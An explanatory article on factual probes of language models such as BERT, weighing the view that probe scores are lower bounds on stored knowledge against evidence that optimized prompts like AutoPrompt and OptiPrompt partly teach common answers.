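# Factual probe scores as lower bounds or overestimates of what language models know

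## How factual probes measure what a model knows

A factual probe tests whether a language model knows a given fact. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. This training, called pretraining, leaves information about the world in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers cannot read a list of facts directly from the weights, so they test the model on a set of facts with known answers, either by querying it or by examining its internal states. The probe score is the share of answers that are correct.

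Building a database of facts takes a lot of labour, because someone has to design its structure and extract its entries from text. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether one could query a language model instead, and published the LAMA ("language model analysis") benchmark to measure how much it would return. They read their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew, since different wording of the prompts might bring out more facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that prompts tuned on example facts partly exploit patterns in those examples, so a high score may overstate what the model had stored. Both readings are still in use, and both rely on the same basic procedure.

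### From a fact to a mark

LAMA represents most of its facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation, researchers wrote one template with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, and used it for every subject in the set. Filling the slot with "Dante" gives the prompt "Dante was born in [MASK]", where [MASK] is the blank.

Most early experiments used BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so a sentence with a blank resembles its pretraining input. BERT gives every word in a fixed vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The probe takes the most probable word as the model's answer and compares it with the recorded object. A match scores one and anything else scores zero, a measure called precision at one.

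The marking is strict, as some predictions by the larger version of BERT in Petroni and colleagues' paper show. The model gets credit for "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]" because its top word was Paris. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, its top word was Rome. It gets no credit, although the right answer, Florence, came second with the same log probability to one decimal place. For "English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]", it predicted "dogs" where the answer key has "dog", and for the politician Gordon Scholes's party it predicted "Labour" where the key has "Labor". Across the main part of the benchmark, BERT ranked the right object among its top ten words in around 60 percent of cases, about twice as often as it ranked it first.

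### From marks to a score

The marks go through two rounds of averaging. The first gives an accuracy for each relation, and the second takes the plain mean of those accuracies:

accuracy of a relation = facts answered correctly ÷ facts tested for that relation

probe score = sum of the relations' accuracies ÷ number of relations

Each relation therefore counts equally in the average, however many facts it contains. In the per-relation results of Zhong and colleagues, the hand-written prompts scored 73.8 percent on the 233 facts for *capital of* and 21.1 percent on the 944 facts for *place of birth*. The mean of the two scores is about 47 percent, whereas pooling all 1,177 facts would give about 32 percent.

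A second quirk is that some relations have one very common answer. For *native language*, more than half of the recorded answers are French. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) calculated that a guesser who ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most frequent answer would score 22.0 percent on the usual measure. They proposed a stricter measure that computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averages over the answers, so that getting every French speaker right counts no more than getting the one speaker of a rare language right. On that measure, the same guesser scores 2.2 percent, and the smaller BERT with hand-written prompts falls from 31.1 to 22.8 percent. The literature calls the usual measure "micro-averaged" and the stricter one "macro-averaged", although the usual one also averages over relations. Probe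 scores below are on the usual measure unless otherwise stated.

### The LAMA benchmark

LAMA draws on four sources, which include common-sense statements and rewritten quiz questions. Later work on probing has mostly focused on one of them, T-REx, which takes its triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. T-REx covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in all, and has one hand-written template per relation. A program matched the facts to passages in Wikipedia, and some of the matches are wrong. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so it very probably stated most of these facts.

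Petroni and colleagues required every answer to be a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads and writes as one unit. Longer answers require extra settings, such as how to weigh long candidates against short ones, which would make the measurement less clear. They also had all the models rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since a model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong words that it could rank above the right one. Because of the single-token limit, a person or place whose name takes several tokens can be the subject of a question but not its answer.

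Results vary a great deal with the kind of relation. The smaller BERT scored 68.0 percent on the two of the 41 relations that are one-to-one (a country has one capital and a capital has one country). It scored 32.4 percent on the 23 relations where many subjects share an object, such as *place of birth*, and 24.7 percent on the 16 where a subject can have several right objects, such as *shares border with*. In these last cases, the benchmark tests one recorded object at a time and removes the other known right answers from the ranking, so that the model isn't penalized for ranking them higher. The mean over all 41 relations was 31.1 percent, which nearly every later paper takes as its starting point.

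LAMA is meant to test pretrained models without further training, so it includes no training data. Anyone who wants to tune a probe has to collect more facts of the same 41 kinds and make sure that none of them is also in the test. A probe tested on Dante's birthplace, for example, may have been tuned on other people's birthplaces but not on his.

### Kinds of probe

*Give Me the Facts!*, a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), sorts factual probes by whether the researcher adapts the input, the model or the output. For interpreting a score, it is more useful to order probes by how much fitting to example facts they involve.

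A hand-written prompt involves no formal procedure for choosing the wording. Its author uses whatever English sentence seems natural.

A prompt can also be chosen from a set of candidates. Jiang and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and turned the connecting words into templates. They also paraphrased existing templates by machine-translating them into German and back. For each relation, they tested up to 40 candidates on a separate set of roughly 950 facts and kept the most accurate. They used these facts only to choose among ready-made prompts. The resulting collection is known as LPAQA. A variant combines several prompts per relation and learns how much weight to give each.

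*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that the prompt be a sentence. Its method places a fixed number of "trigger" tokens, typically five, between the subject and the blank, and these tokens start out as blanks too. At each step, the method shortlists replacements for one trigger token using the model's gradient, which indicates how a small change in the input would change the probability of the right answers. It then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens and keeps the best. The search uses up to 1,000 facts per relation, with a fifth of them set aside to pick the final prompt. The resulting prompts mostly make no sense to people.

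OptiPrompt, the method of Zhong and colleagues, trains vectors instead of choosing tokens. A model converts each token into a vector, which in the smaller BERT is a list of 768 numbers. OptiPrompt adjusts such vectors directly by gradient descent on 800 facts per relation, without changing the model's weights. The vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary. With five vectors, OptiPrompt can adjust 3,840 numbers for each relation, whereas LPAQA chooses among 40 sentences.

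The relation *country of citizenship* shows the progression. Zhong and colleagues ran all four kinds of prompt on the smaller BERT, with X as the place for the subject's name:

| Kind of prompt | Wording for *country of citizenship* | Score on this relation (%) | Score on all 41 relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (LAMA) | X is [MASK] citizen | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| Chosen from candidates (LPAQA) | X is a citizen of [MASK] | 41.5 | 34.1 |
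| Searched tokens (AutoPrompt) | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK] | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Trained vectors (OptiPrompt) | X v₁ [MASK] v₂, where v₁ and v₂ start as the vectors for "is" and "citizen" | 47.1 | 48.6 |

All four rows test the same model. The zero in the first row very likely comes from a grammatical mismatch, because "X is [MASK] citizen" invites an adjective while the answer key lists countries. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, the hand-written prompt produced "Danish", but even "Norwegian" would have been marked wrong. The zero is therefore poor evidence that BERT doesn't know these facts. The later rows are harder to interpret. The prompt about badminton and international representation may well match the way nationalities appeared in BERT's pretraining text. It may also steer the model towards countries that were common among the 1,000 example facts, and the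 score alone does not distinguish these two effects.

In fine-tuning, the researcher continues training the model on example questions and answers, which can change all its weights, about 110 million in the smaller BERT. On a slightly reduced version of the test, Zhong and colleagues got 51.9 percent with fine-tuning, compared with 50.8 percent with trained vectors and 30.6 percent with the hand-written prompts. Researchers have also fine-tuned T5, a model that generates text, to answer quiz questions without access to documents. Youssef and colleagues warn that the questions used for training can overlap with those used for testing.

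The last kind of probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's internal activity as it processes text, rather than from its answer. For instance, the classifier might predict whether two countries share a border from the model's internal representations of their names. Its place at the end of the list is debatable because it usually has far fewer adjustable numbers than a fine-tuned model, but it does learn its task entirely from examples. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the main weakness of this approach as the difficulty of telling whether a good result comes from the model or the added probe. The approach is attractive because it might detect facts that the model never puts into words. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as this surplus of internal over expressed knowledge.

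Most probes of current models no longer use a single blank, since these models write whole answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, treat a fact as a proposition linking two entities, which need not reduce to a relation from a fixed list. They ask the model each question eight times, have a second model grade the answers, and count the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes either of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it passes all four ordinary questions, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. A model can encode a fact without knowing it under these definitions, so a score means little without its pass rule. Nearly all these probes test recall, the production of an answer. *The Future of Facts*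 (2026) separates recall from recognition and argues that the literature has treated the two as one ability.

### Two ways to be wrong

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as predicting the masked object correctly. Taken literally, this means a model cannot answer correctly without knowing the fact. Calling the score a lower bound therefore requires a separate term for what it bounds. Here, a fact is *stored* if the model can in principle answer it because of what pretraining left in its weights about that subject and that relation. A probe can then make two errors. It can miss a stored fact, as the hand-written citizenship prompt presumably did many times. It can also get an unstored fact right, as when a model with no information about a particular person answers "French" for their native language and happens to be correct.

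The score combines the two errors:

score = stored facts − stored facts missed + unstored facts answered correctly

where every term is a share of the facts tested. The score is a lower bound when it is no higher than the share of stored facts, which holds as long as the misses are at least as numerous as the undeserved hits. When the undeserved hits outnumber the misses, the score is an overestimate. Suppose a model stores 40 of 100 facts. A first probe misses 15 of them and gets 5 others right, for a score of 30. After tuning, the probe misses only 10 but gets 20 others right, and the score is 50. The first score was a valid lower bound and the second is not. Of the 20 points gained, 5 came from *elicitation*, which means getting the model to give answers it already stores. The other 15 came from somewhere else. If they came from information in the probe, its training data or its examples,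 the tuning was *teaching*.

A lower bound on the total number of facts a model knows also does not establish whether it knows a particular fact, such as a dangerous or private one. The first probe in this example underestimates the total, but one in six of the model's correct answers on it concerns a fact that the model does not store.

Shin and colleagues wrote that badly constructed prompts make performance artificially low, while classifiers with learned parameters are prone to false positives. They therefore called prompting a lower bound on what a model knows. But AutoPrompt uses example facts to search for its prompts, and OptiPrompt trains thousands of numbers on such facts, so these methods may also produce false positives. Interpreting a probe's score requires knowing whether the number of stored facts it misses is larger than the number of unstored facts it gets right. The balance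 may well differ between a hand-written sentence and a trained vector, and the score alone doesn't measure either error.

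## The case that a probe score is a lower bound

On the lower-bound view, a probe can miss some of the facts that a model stores, but the model must store a fact to get it right. Errors can therefore only make the score too low. If a prompt gets 31 percent of the facts right, the model stores at least 31 percent of them, and a higher score from a better prompt is closer to the true figure.

### One template per relation

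Petroni and colleagues argued that a probe score is a lower bound when they explained why LAMA has a single hand-written template for each relation. For some relations, they had found that other templates worked better or worse with a given model. The model stores the same facts whichever template is used, so a template with a lower score must miss facts that another would bring out, and LAMA's own templates probably miss some too.

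The paper compares this with querying a traditional database, which stores each relation under a fixed name. If the name is "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the database returns nothing, so its measured accuracy is zero even if it holds the employer of every person in the test. Database users can look up the right name, but a language model has no official name for a relation, so the researcher has to guess which wording will work.

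The database analogy supports only half of the lower-bound view. A badly worded query can miss correct answers in both a database and a language model. But a database returns nothing when it can't match a query, whereas a model always ranks some word first, so it can also get others right by luck.

Petroni and colleagues also measured how much wording affects a model's predictions. For up to 100 facts per relation, they found ten Wikipedia sentences stating each fact, hid the object in every sentence and recorded how highly each model ranked it. The ranks varied less for BERT than for two of the other models, which had trained on less of Wikipedia. A fixed template may therefore lower some models' scores more than others', although BERT's ranks may also have varied less because its pretraining text included more of the test sentences.

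### Facts learned in other words

Jiang and colleagues suggested that a model might store a fact and still fail the template because it learned the fact from text with quite different wording. A model pretrained on the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may not complete "Barack Obama was born in" correctly. If different facts of the same kind appeared in different wordings, no single template would work for all of them.

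Their example is DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. When they gave BERT "DirectX is developed by" with a blank at the end, its top answer was Intel, with Microsoft second. Microsoft came first when the blank was before "released the DirectX" and, narrowly, when it was after "DirectX is created by".

They mined prompts from Wikipedia on the assumption that a sentence naming both the subject and the object of a known fact usually expresses the relation. The simplest method keeps the words between the two names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "X was born in Y". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", because "capital" comes before both names. For such cases, they used a program that analyses grammar to find the chain of words linking the two names, and kept the whole phrase that the chain spans, which gives "capital of X is Y". Mining also produces useless prompts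 such as "X, Y". They discarded prompts longer than ten words and those containing only punctuation and very common words, then kept the 40 most frequent of the rest.

To paraphrase an existing prompt, the translation system produced seven German versions and translated each back in seven ways, giving 49 candidates. For example, "X shares a border with Y" might become "X adjoins Y". The candidates were then ranked by the probability the translation system assigned to the round trip.

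Besides choosing the most accurate prompt for each relation, they tried combining several by averaging the log probabilities that the prompts give each answer. The most elaborate option was to learn a weight for each prompt:

score of an answer = sum over prompts of (weight of the prompt × log probability of the answer with that prompt)

The weights for a relation are positive and add up to one, and training adjusts them to make the correct answers to the example facts as probable as possible. Because the formula uses logarithms, an answer that is very improbable with any heavily weighted prompt gets a low score. One prompt tends to get much more weight than the others. For *owned by*, "X is owned by Y" had a weight of 0.485, while "X was acquired by Y" and "X division of Y" had 0.151 each.

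### What the better prompts brought out

The table gives the results of Jiang and colleagues in percent. The stricter measure is the one that averages over distinct answers.

| Prompts | Smaller BERT | Smaller BERT, stricter measure | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1 | 22.8 | 39.4 |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6 | 26.6 | 43.9 |
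| Correct with any prompt | 52.6 | 38.0 | 56.1 |

The last row counts a fact as correct if at least one prompt produces the right answer. Nobody could use this method to answer questions, because picking the prompt requires knowing the answer. On the lower-bound view, though, it gives the most informative figure in the table. If every correct answer comes from a stored fact, the smaller BERT stores at least 52.6 percent of the facts tested, and the hand-written prompts missed at least two-fifths of the facts it stores. Without that condition the inference fails, because trying many prompts also gives a model many chances to be right by luck.

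On the stricter measure, the best single prompts gained nothing, compared with three points on the usual measure, and the weighted ensemble gained 3.8 points instead of 8.5. Much of the improvement was therefore on common answers, which a model is most likely to get right by guessing. Jiang and colleagues point out that they trained the ensemble's weights on individual facts, which favours the usual measure.

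### Evidence for elicitation

Some of the largest gains came from changing one word. Replacing "X plays in Y position" with "X plays at Y position" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23.2 points, and replacing "was created in" with "was made in" raised accuracy on countries of origin by 10.8 points. The word "at" contains no information about any athlete, which suggests that the additional answers were already in the model. More generally, choosing one prompt out of 40 can convey at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information from the example facts, which is far too little to supply the answers to hundreds of separate questions.

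However, a prompt can raise the score just by favouring one common answer, and this probably happened with the athletes. Zhong and colleagues' per-relation results include an LPAQA prompt with the same gain on this relation. These results imply that about 225 of its 226 correct answers were "midfielder", the most common position, and that it got only about one of the other 555 athletes right. The new wording may have clarified what kind of answer the question required, but there is little sign that it brought out what BERT had stored about individual players.

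The gain on *subclass of* is more convincing. "X is a type of Y" scored 22.7 points higher than "X is a subclass of Y", a phrase that few people use outside technical writing. Jiang and colleagues found that mined prompts helped most where the hand-written prompt had complicated grammar or unusual wording. Prompts that followed the usual grammatical patterns for stating a relation, such as a verb followed by a preposition, also tended to rank higher. Both findings are consistent with the idea that good prompts work by resembling the model's training text.

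Another argument for elicitation is that the prompt weights transfer between models. Weights trained on the larger BERT gave 40.1 percent on the smaller one, slightly more than the 39.6 percent from its own weights. Weights trained on the smaller BERT gave 42.2 percent on the larger one, compared with 43.9 percent from its own. The method also worked with ERNIE, a model of about the same size as the smaller BERT that draws on additional information about people, places and things. ERNIE scored 32.1 percent with hand-written prompts, 40.5 percent with weights trained on BERT and 43.8 percent with its own. This is good evidence that the weights don't merely exploit quirks of one model, since they should then have been much less useful on another. But all the weights came from the same example facts, so any hints those facts contain about likely answers would transfer too. The transfer therefore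 doesn't show whether the weights draw out knowledge the models already had or teach them likely answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tried LAMA-UHN, a harder version of the benchmark without the facts that are easy to guess from the names in them. The smaller BERT rose from 21.3 percent with hand-written prompts to 29.4 percent with the weighted ensemble. This gain of 8.1 points is almost as large as the one on the full benchmark, so guessing from names probably accounts for little of the improvement.

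On a separate part of LAMA, which covers people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, the same ensemble raised the score only from 9.8 to 10.4 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because birth dates are so hard that only one prompt got any of them right. "Was born in" is also such a common phrase that there may be little left to improve. A less favourable explanation is that common answers help little on these questions. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 4.4 percent on this part and 22.0 percent on the main part of the benchmark.

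### Searching for the prompt token by token

If wording is the obstacle, the search for better prompts need not be limited to sentences that people write. Jiang and colleagues tried using the model's gradients to guide the search, but found the process unstable and the resulting English often unnatural. They then tried a simpler method that replaced one word at a time with the word to which the model assigned the highest probability in that position. The any-prompt figure rose from 47.9 to 50.8 percent, while the weighted ensemble's score fell from 38.1 to 37.5 percent. They suspected that some of the new prompts fitted the example facts too closely.

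Shin and colleagues made gradient search work with AutoPrompt. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and running the model on every possible replacement for a trigger token would be very slow. AutoPrompt instead estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient:

estimated benefit of token w = (vector of w) · (gradient of the log probability of the right answer)

The gradient is with respect to the vector currently in the trigger's position. It points in the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the right answer, so a token whose vector lies far in that direction is a promising replacement. Computing the estimates for the whole vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model. Because these are only estimates, AutoPrompt checks the shortlisted tokens by running the model on a different batch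 of example facts.

Shin and colleagues saw that such a search might inflate the score by putting common answers into the prompt, so they barred it from using proper nouns or any token that was a correct answer in the example facts. They reported 42.9 percent with five trigger tokens and 43.3 percent with seven, and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated. Zhong and colleagues got 42.2 percent when they re-evaluated the published five-token prompts, and suspected that the score differed because the two papers had used slightly different lists of permitted answers.

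AutoPrompt also provides some of the best evidence that probes miss stored facts. For *capital of*, its prompt scored 56.2 percent and the hand-written sentence scored 73.8 percent on the same 233 facts. Guessing a common answer barely helps here, because almost no two capitals share a country. AutoPrompt therefore very likely missed at least 40 facts that BERT stores, even though its average over all relations was much higher than that of the hand-written sentences.

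Shin and colleagues kept to the lower-bound view when they compared models. On a set of facts suitable for both, BERT scored 45.2 percent and RoBERTa, a later model of the same general design, scored 40.0 percent. Because both scores are lower bounds, they cannot establish which model knows more. Shin and colleagues warned that the result did not mean RoBERTa knew less, since its prompts might have missed more of what it knew.

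### Wording still matters in current models

Newer models remain sensitive to phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested models with one, three and eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and paraphrased only the wrong options. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell by about 12 to 13 percent. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models also answered several questions correctly in their own words but failed them in multiple-choice form. Phrasing had smaller but visible effects on frontier models. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, found that even prompt changes that preserve meaning considerably affect which facts a model appears not to know.

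These results strengthen the case that no single wording brings out everything a model stores. But the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate, because a change of wording can add lucky answers as well as make stored facts easier to retrieve. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) estimates knowledge by placing example facts in the model's input. This method outperformed both hand-written and mined prompts on a range of open-source models, but its scores call for the same caution, because examples can teach the model as well as elicit what it already stores.

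### What the argument assumes

The lower-bound argument assumes that if a model answers correctly with any prompt, it has stored the fact. If this is true, the score can never exceed the share of facts the model stores, combining correct answers from many prompts still gives a lower bound, and every increase in the score tightens that bound.

A single score can be a lower bound even if it includes some lucky answers, provided the probe misses at least as many stored facts. The claim that a better-scoring prompt gives a better estimate requires more, because the additional correct answers must come from stored facts. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that link them. A model that only associates Dante with Florence will correctly give Florence as his birthplace, but it will also give Florence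 as the place he died, which was Ravenna.

For optimized prompts, the lower-bound argument also assumes that held-out facts cannot be predicted from the facts used for tuning. Zhong and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in order to challenge it. Under it, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born. They contrast this with inferring someone's nationality from their birthplace and the country it belongs to. If facts of the same relation are independent, keeping the test facts out of the tuning data is enough to prevent tuning from teaching them.

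This separation prevents a prompt from being tuned on Donne's birthplace, but the prompt can still be tuned towards cities where many people were born. Shin and colleagues acknowledged a related problem. When the training data was unbalanced, their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

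## The case that optimized prompts teach the answers

Researchers select or train an optimized prompt to raise accuracy on a set of known facts. The lower-bound argument holds only if those facts do not help predict the test facts, which are left out of the tuning data. Zhong and colleagues found that they do help. A simple program fitted only to the tuning facts, with no language model, answers about a quarter of the LAMA benchmark correctly. Their doubts also applied to their own method, OptiPrompt, which had the highest score yet reported on LAMA.

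### How OptiPrompt works

OptiPrompt replaces AutoPrompt's searched tokens with trained vectors. Zhong and colleagues considered the restriction to real tokens artificial, since the rest of the network can process any vector of the right length. The input for Dante's birthplace looks like this:

Dante v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ [MASK]

Every relation has its own vectors, which start either at random values or at the vectors for the words of LAMA's hand-written prompt. Training runs the model on 16 example facts at a time and computes a loss:

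loss = − average over the example facts of log (probability of the right answer)

The loss is zero if every right answer has a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training goes through the 800 example facts for a relation ten times, with another 200 set aside for development.

The optimized vectors can capture what the example facts have in common. The loss falls if they steer the model towards places of birth instead of places of death. It also falls if they make common birthplaces more probable for every subject. The vectors are poorly suited to storing individual answers because the same ones are used for every subject, and stored answers would not help on held-out facts anyway.

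OptiPrompt scored 47.6 percent on LAMA with five random starting vectors, 48.1 percent with ten, and 48.6 percent when it started from the hand-written prompts. AutoPrompt had scored 42.2 percent. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, OptiPrompt scored 38.4 percent and AutoPrompt 31.3 percent. The hand-written prompts remained best only on the two relations between countries and capitals. Zhong and colleagues speculate that very few prompts bring out capitals accurately and that gradient descent has trouble finding those prompts.

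If probe scores are lower bounds, these results mean that BERT stores at least 6.4 percentage points more of the facts than AutoPrompt had revealed. Zhong and colleagues asked whether that conclusion was justified.

### What the example facts give away

They first checked whether anyone could predict LAMA's answers from the example facts alone. The simplest pattern is the class prior, which is how often each answer occurs for a relation, whatever the subject. Always giving the most frequent answer among the example facts scores 17.3 percent on LAMA. The 22.0 percent for always giving the most frequent answer is a little higher, presumably because it uses the frequencies in the test itself. Some relations are very lopsided, such as *continent*, where 72 percent of the answers are Antarctica.

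The second program, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name:

score of an answer = share of example facts with that answer × product over the tokens in the name of (how typical the token is of subjects with that answer)

The program estimates how typical a token is by counting, and adds one to each count so that an unfamiliar token does not reduce the whole product to zero. It scores 24.6 percent. For *manufacturer*, it learns that an item with "Chevrolet" in its name is probably made by Chevrolet. For *member of*, it apparently learns that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA.

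| Facts tested | Majority label (%) | Naive Bayes (%) | Hand-written prompts (%) | OptiPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 relations | 17.3 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 48.6 |
| Countries and capitals | 0.2 | 0.3 | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| *Manufacturer* | 8.9 | 62.0 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| *Member of* | 2.2 | 59.6 | 67.1 | 64.0 |

The two programs get almost no capitals right, so such patterns can't explain BERT's high scores there. For manufacturers, a score of 87.3 percent is much weaker evidence of stored facts, because a program that only counts words can get most of the answers right.

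### Probing a model without its stored facts

These patterns could exist without tuned prompts using them, so Zhong and colleagues ran two controls, which apply the same probing procedure to a model whose stored facts have been removed. In one, they randomized every weight in BERT before tuning the prompts, so any success had to come from the example facts. In the other, they randomized only the token vectors.

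With random weights, AutoPrompt got nothing right, but OptiPrompt still scored about 17 percent, averaged across relations. With random token vectors, AutoPrompt scored about 4 percent and OptiPrompt about 20 percent. Most, but not all, of the correct answers were majority labels. For *languages spoken*, OptiPrompt scored 25.3 percent with random weights, and the majority label accounted for only 7.3 points of that. It answered English for some people and French for others, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it did so at random or had picked up a link between names and languages. For *member of*, OptiPrompt scored 45.8 percent with random token vectors, almost none of it from the majority label. OptiPrompt had probably learned the same association between football and FIFA as Naive Bayes had.

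Fine-tuning the randomized networks gave somewhat higher scores of about 21 and 26 percent, so the example facts contain patterns that prompt tuning didn't capture in these controls. Prompts are also hard to tune on a randomized network. AutoPrompt's score of zero therefore doesn't show that its prompts teach nothing when the search uses the real BERT.

Subtracting the control score from 48.6 percent doesn't reliably measure how many of the facts BERT stores. The result could be too low, because BERT may well store that a particular person speaks French even though a guesser would get the same question right. It could also be too high, because a pretrained network already represents names and languages in an orderly way and so may be easier to teach than a random one.

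The controls are more useful for comparing models. On a reduced version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 52.7 percent with the larger BERT and 50.8 percent with the smaller one. With random weights, the larger network scored slightly lower, at 19.3 percent compared with 19.9 percent. Since the larger network seems no better at learning from the example facts, Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger BERT may store about one or two percent more of the facts.

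### Prompts that return the majority label

The most striking evidence from the real BERT is an AutoPrompt prompt for *position held*: "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]". It produces "bishop" for all 892 test subjects. About 27 percent of them were bishops, so the prompt scores about 27 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for the hand-written prompt. BERT may store the fact that some of these people were bishops, but the correct answers are no evidence of it, because tuning found a prompt that gives the same answer for every subject.

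Five other AutoPrompt prompts return the majority label more than 95 percent of the time: jazz for musical genre, midfielder for athletes' positions, politician for occupation, IBM for employer and piano for instrument. Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and the example facts' answers from the prompts, but the ban doesn't cover a word like "consecrated", which often occurs near "bishop". OptiPrompt has no such ban, and Zhong and colleagues found that it also overuses the majority label.

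Even LPAQA, which only chooses among readable sentences, is affected. For *position held*, its prompt adds one word to the hand-written one, changing "X has the position of [MASK]" to "X has the position of a [MASK]". This raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, nearly twice the true share, and increases accuracy from 8.0 to 16.1 percent. Although choosing one prompt from a few dozen cannot supply hundreds of separate answers, it can easily favour the same answer for every subject.

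The same bias that lets an optimized prompt teach some answers can also make a probe miss stored facts that the model would have given with different wording. Asked which continent the Welsh mountain Snowdon is in, BERT answered "Europe" with the LPAQA prompt but "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. Asked who made the SNES-CD, a games console accessory, it correctly answered "Sony" with the LPAQA prompt but "IBM" with the other two.

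### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided the facts in LAMA by whether their answers could be predicted from the example facts. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of the two randomized and fine-tuned versions of BERT could predict it, and hard otherwise. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

| Prompts | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
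| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

As on the full test, these are averages over relations, so they cannot be combined by weighting them by the numbers of easy and hard facts. The single easy fact for *capital of* counts as much in the first column as all 791 easy facts for *manufacturer*.

OptiPrompt scores 34.1 points higher than hand-written prompts on easy facts and 8.7 points higher on hard ones. Most of AutoPrompt's improvement over hand-written prompts seems to come from teaching the answers, since it gains 26.7 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt improves on AutoPrompt by almost as much on hard facts (6.3 points) as on easy ones (7.4). Zhong and colleagues concluded that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the example facts and at eliciting what BERT stores. If so, at least some of the 6.4 points they had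 asked about come from stored facts.

Some individual answers fit the view that optimized prompts teach the answers. The hand-written and LPAQA prompts gave London, the majority label, as the place where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked. AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen, and OptiPrompt gave the correct answer, Oslo. For the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King, AutoPrompt gave Montreal and OptiPrompt correctly gave Ottawa.

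The per-relation results suggest that much of the gain on hard facts came from fixing badly worded prompts. The hand-written prompt for *continent* is "X is located in [MASK]", and "Wales" is a correct completion for Snowdon. The *religion* prompt contains the phrase "the [MASK] religion", which invites an adjective, as the citizenship prompt does. On hard facts, OptiPrompt raised *continent* from 3.0 to 50.7 percent, *religion* from 1.4 to 53.0 and *country of citizenship* from 0.0 to 39.0. These three relations account for about 3.4 points of the 8.7-point gain. Clarifying the kind of answer needed is a legitimate way to elicit stored facts, but it also improves the odds of a correct guess, particularly for continents, because there are only a handful.

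On some relations, the tuned vectors were less accurate on hard facts than the hand-written sentence, scoring 14.0 rather than 34.9 percent for *member of* and 1.4 rather than 7.5 percent for *instrument*. The split contributes to such drops. It puts most facts whose answer is the majority label among the easy ones, so a prompt that overuses this label gains little accuracy from it on hard facts. This makes OptiPrompt's average gain on hard facts more impressive.

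Zhong and colleagues warn that a fact counts as hard only because their three models failed to predict it. A better model might find patterns in the example facts that these three missed. BERT may also store some of the easy facts, since the hand-written prompts, which aren't tuned on the example facts, already get 41.5 percent of easy facts right. The split therefore doesn't show which correct answers were taught and which were elicited.

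It also cannot show how BERT arrived at any one answer. Zhong and colleagues list four possibilities: the tuned prompt may favour a common answer, the prompt may have learned a link between names and answers, BERT may have inferred the answer from the name, or BERT may store information about the particular subject. For example, OptiPrompt correctly gave "actor" as the profession of someone called Dude Harlino, but so did Naive Bayes, whose only input was the name. Zhong and colleagues suggest distinguishing these possibilities by tracing predictions back to specific training examples. They also caution against treating what optimized prompts recover as real facts, since training any statistical model to predict facts about people is likely to teach it stereotypes.

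### Tests where common answers do not help

Two years later, Youssef and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether optimized prompts score higher because they leak new knowledge into the model. Researchers working on similar methods had drawn opposite conclusions.

In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) independently developed prompts made of trained vectors and took their high scores as evidence that earlier work had underestimated what language models know. Their method combines several trained prompts for each relation. To show why adjusting vectors helps, they give the prompt "X performed until his death in Y", which suits a male singer but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Training can weaken "performed" and "his" without finding replacement words.

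Qin and Eisner also found that prompts that started from random vectors did nearly as well as those that started from real sentences, and concluded that the knowledge is easy to elicit. But the starting wording would also matter little if the facts used to train the prompts supplied many of the answers.

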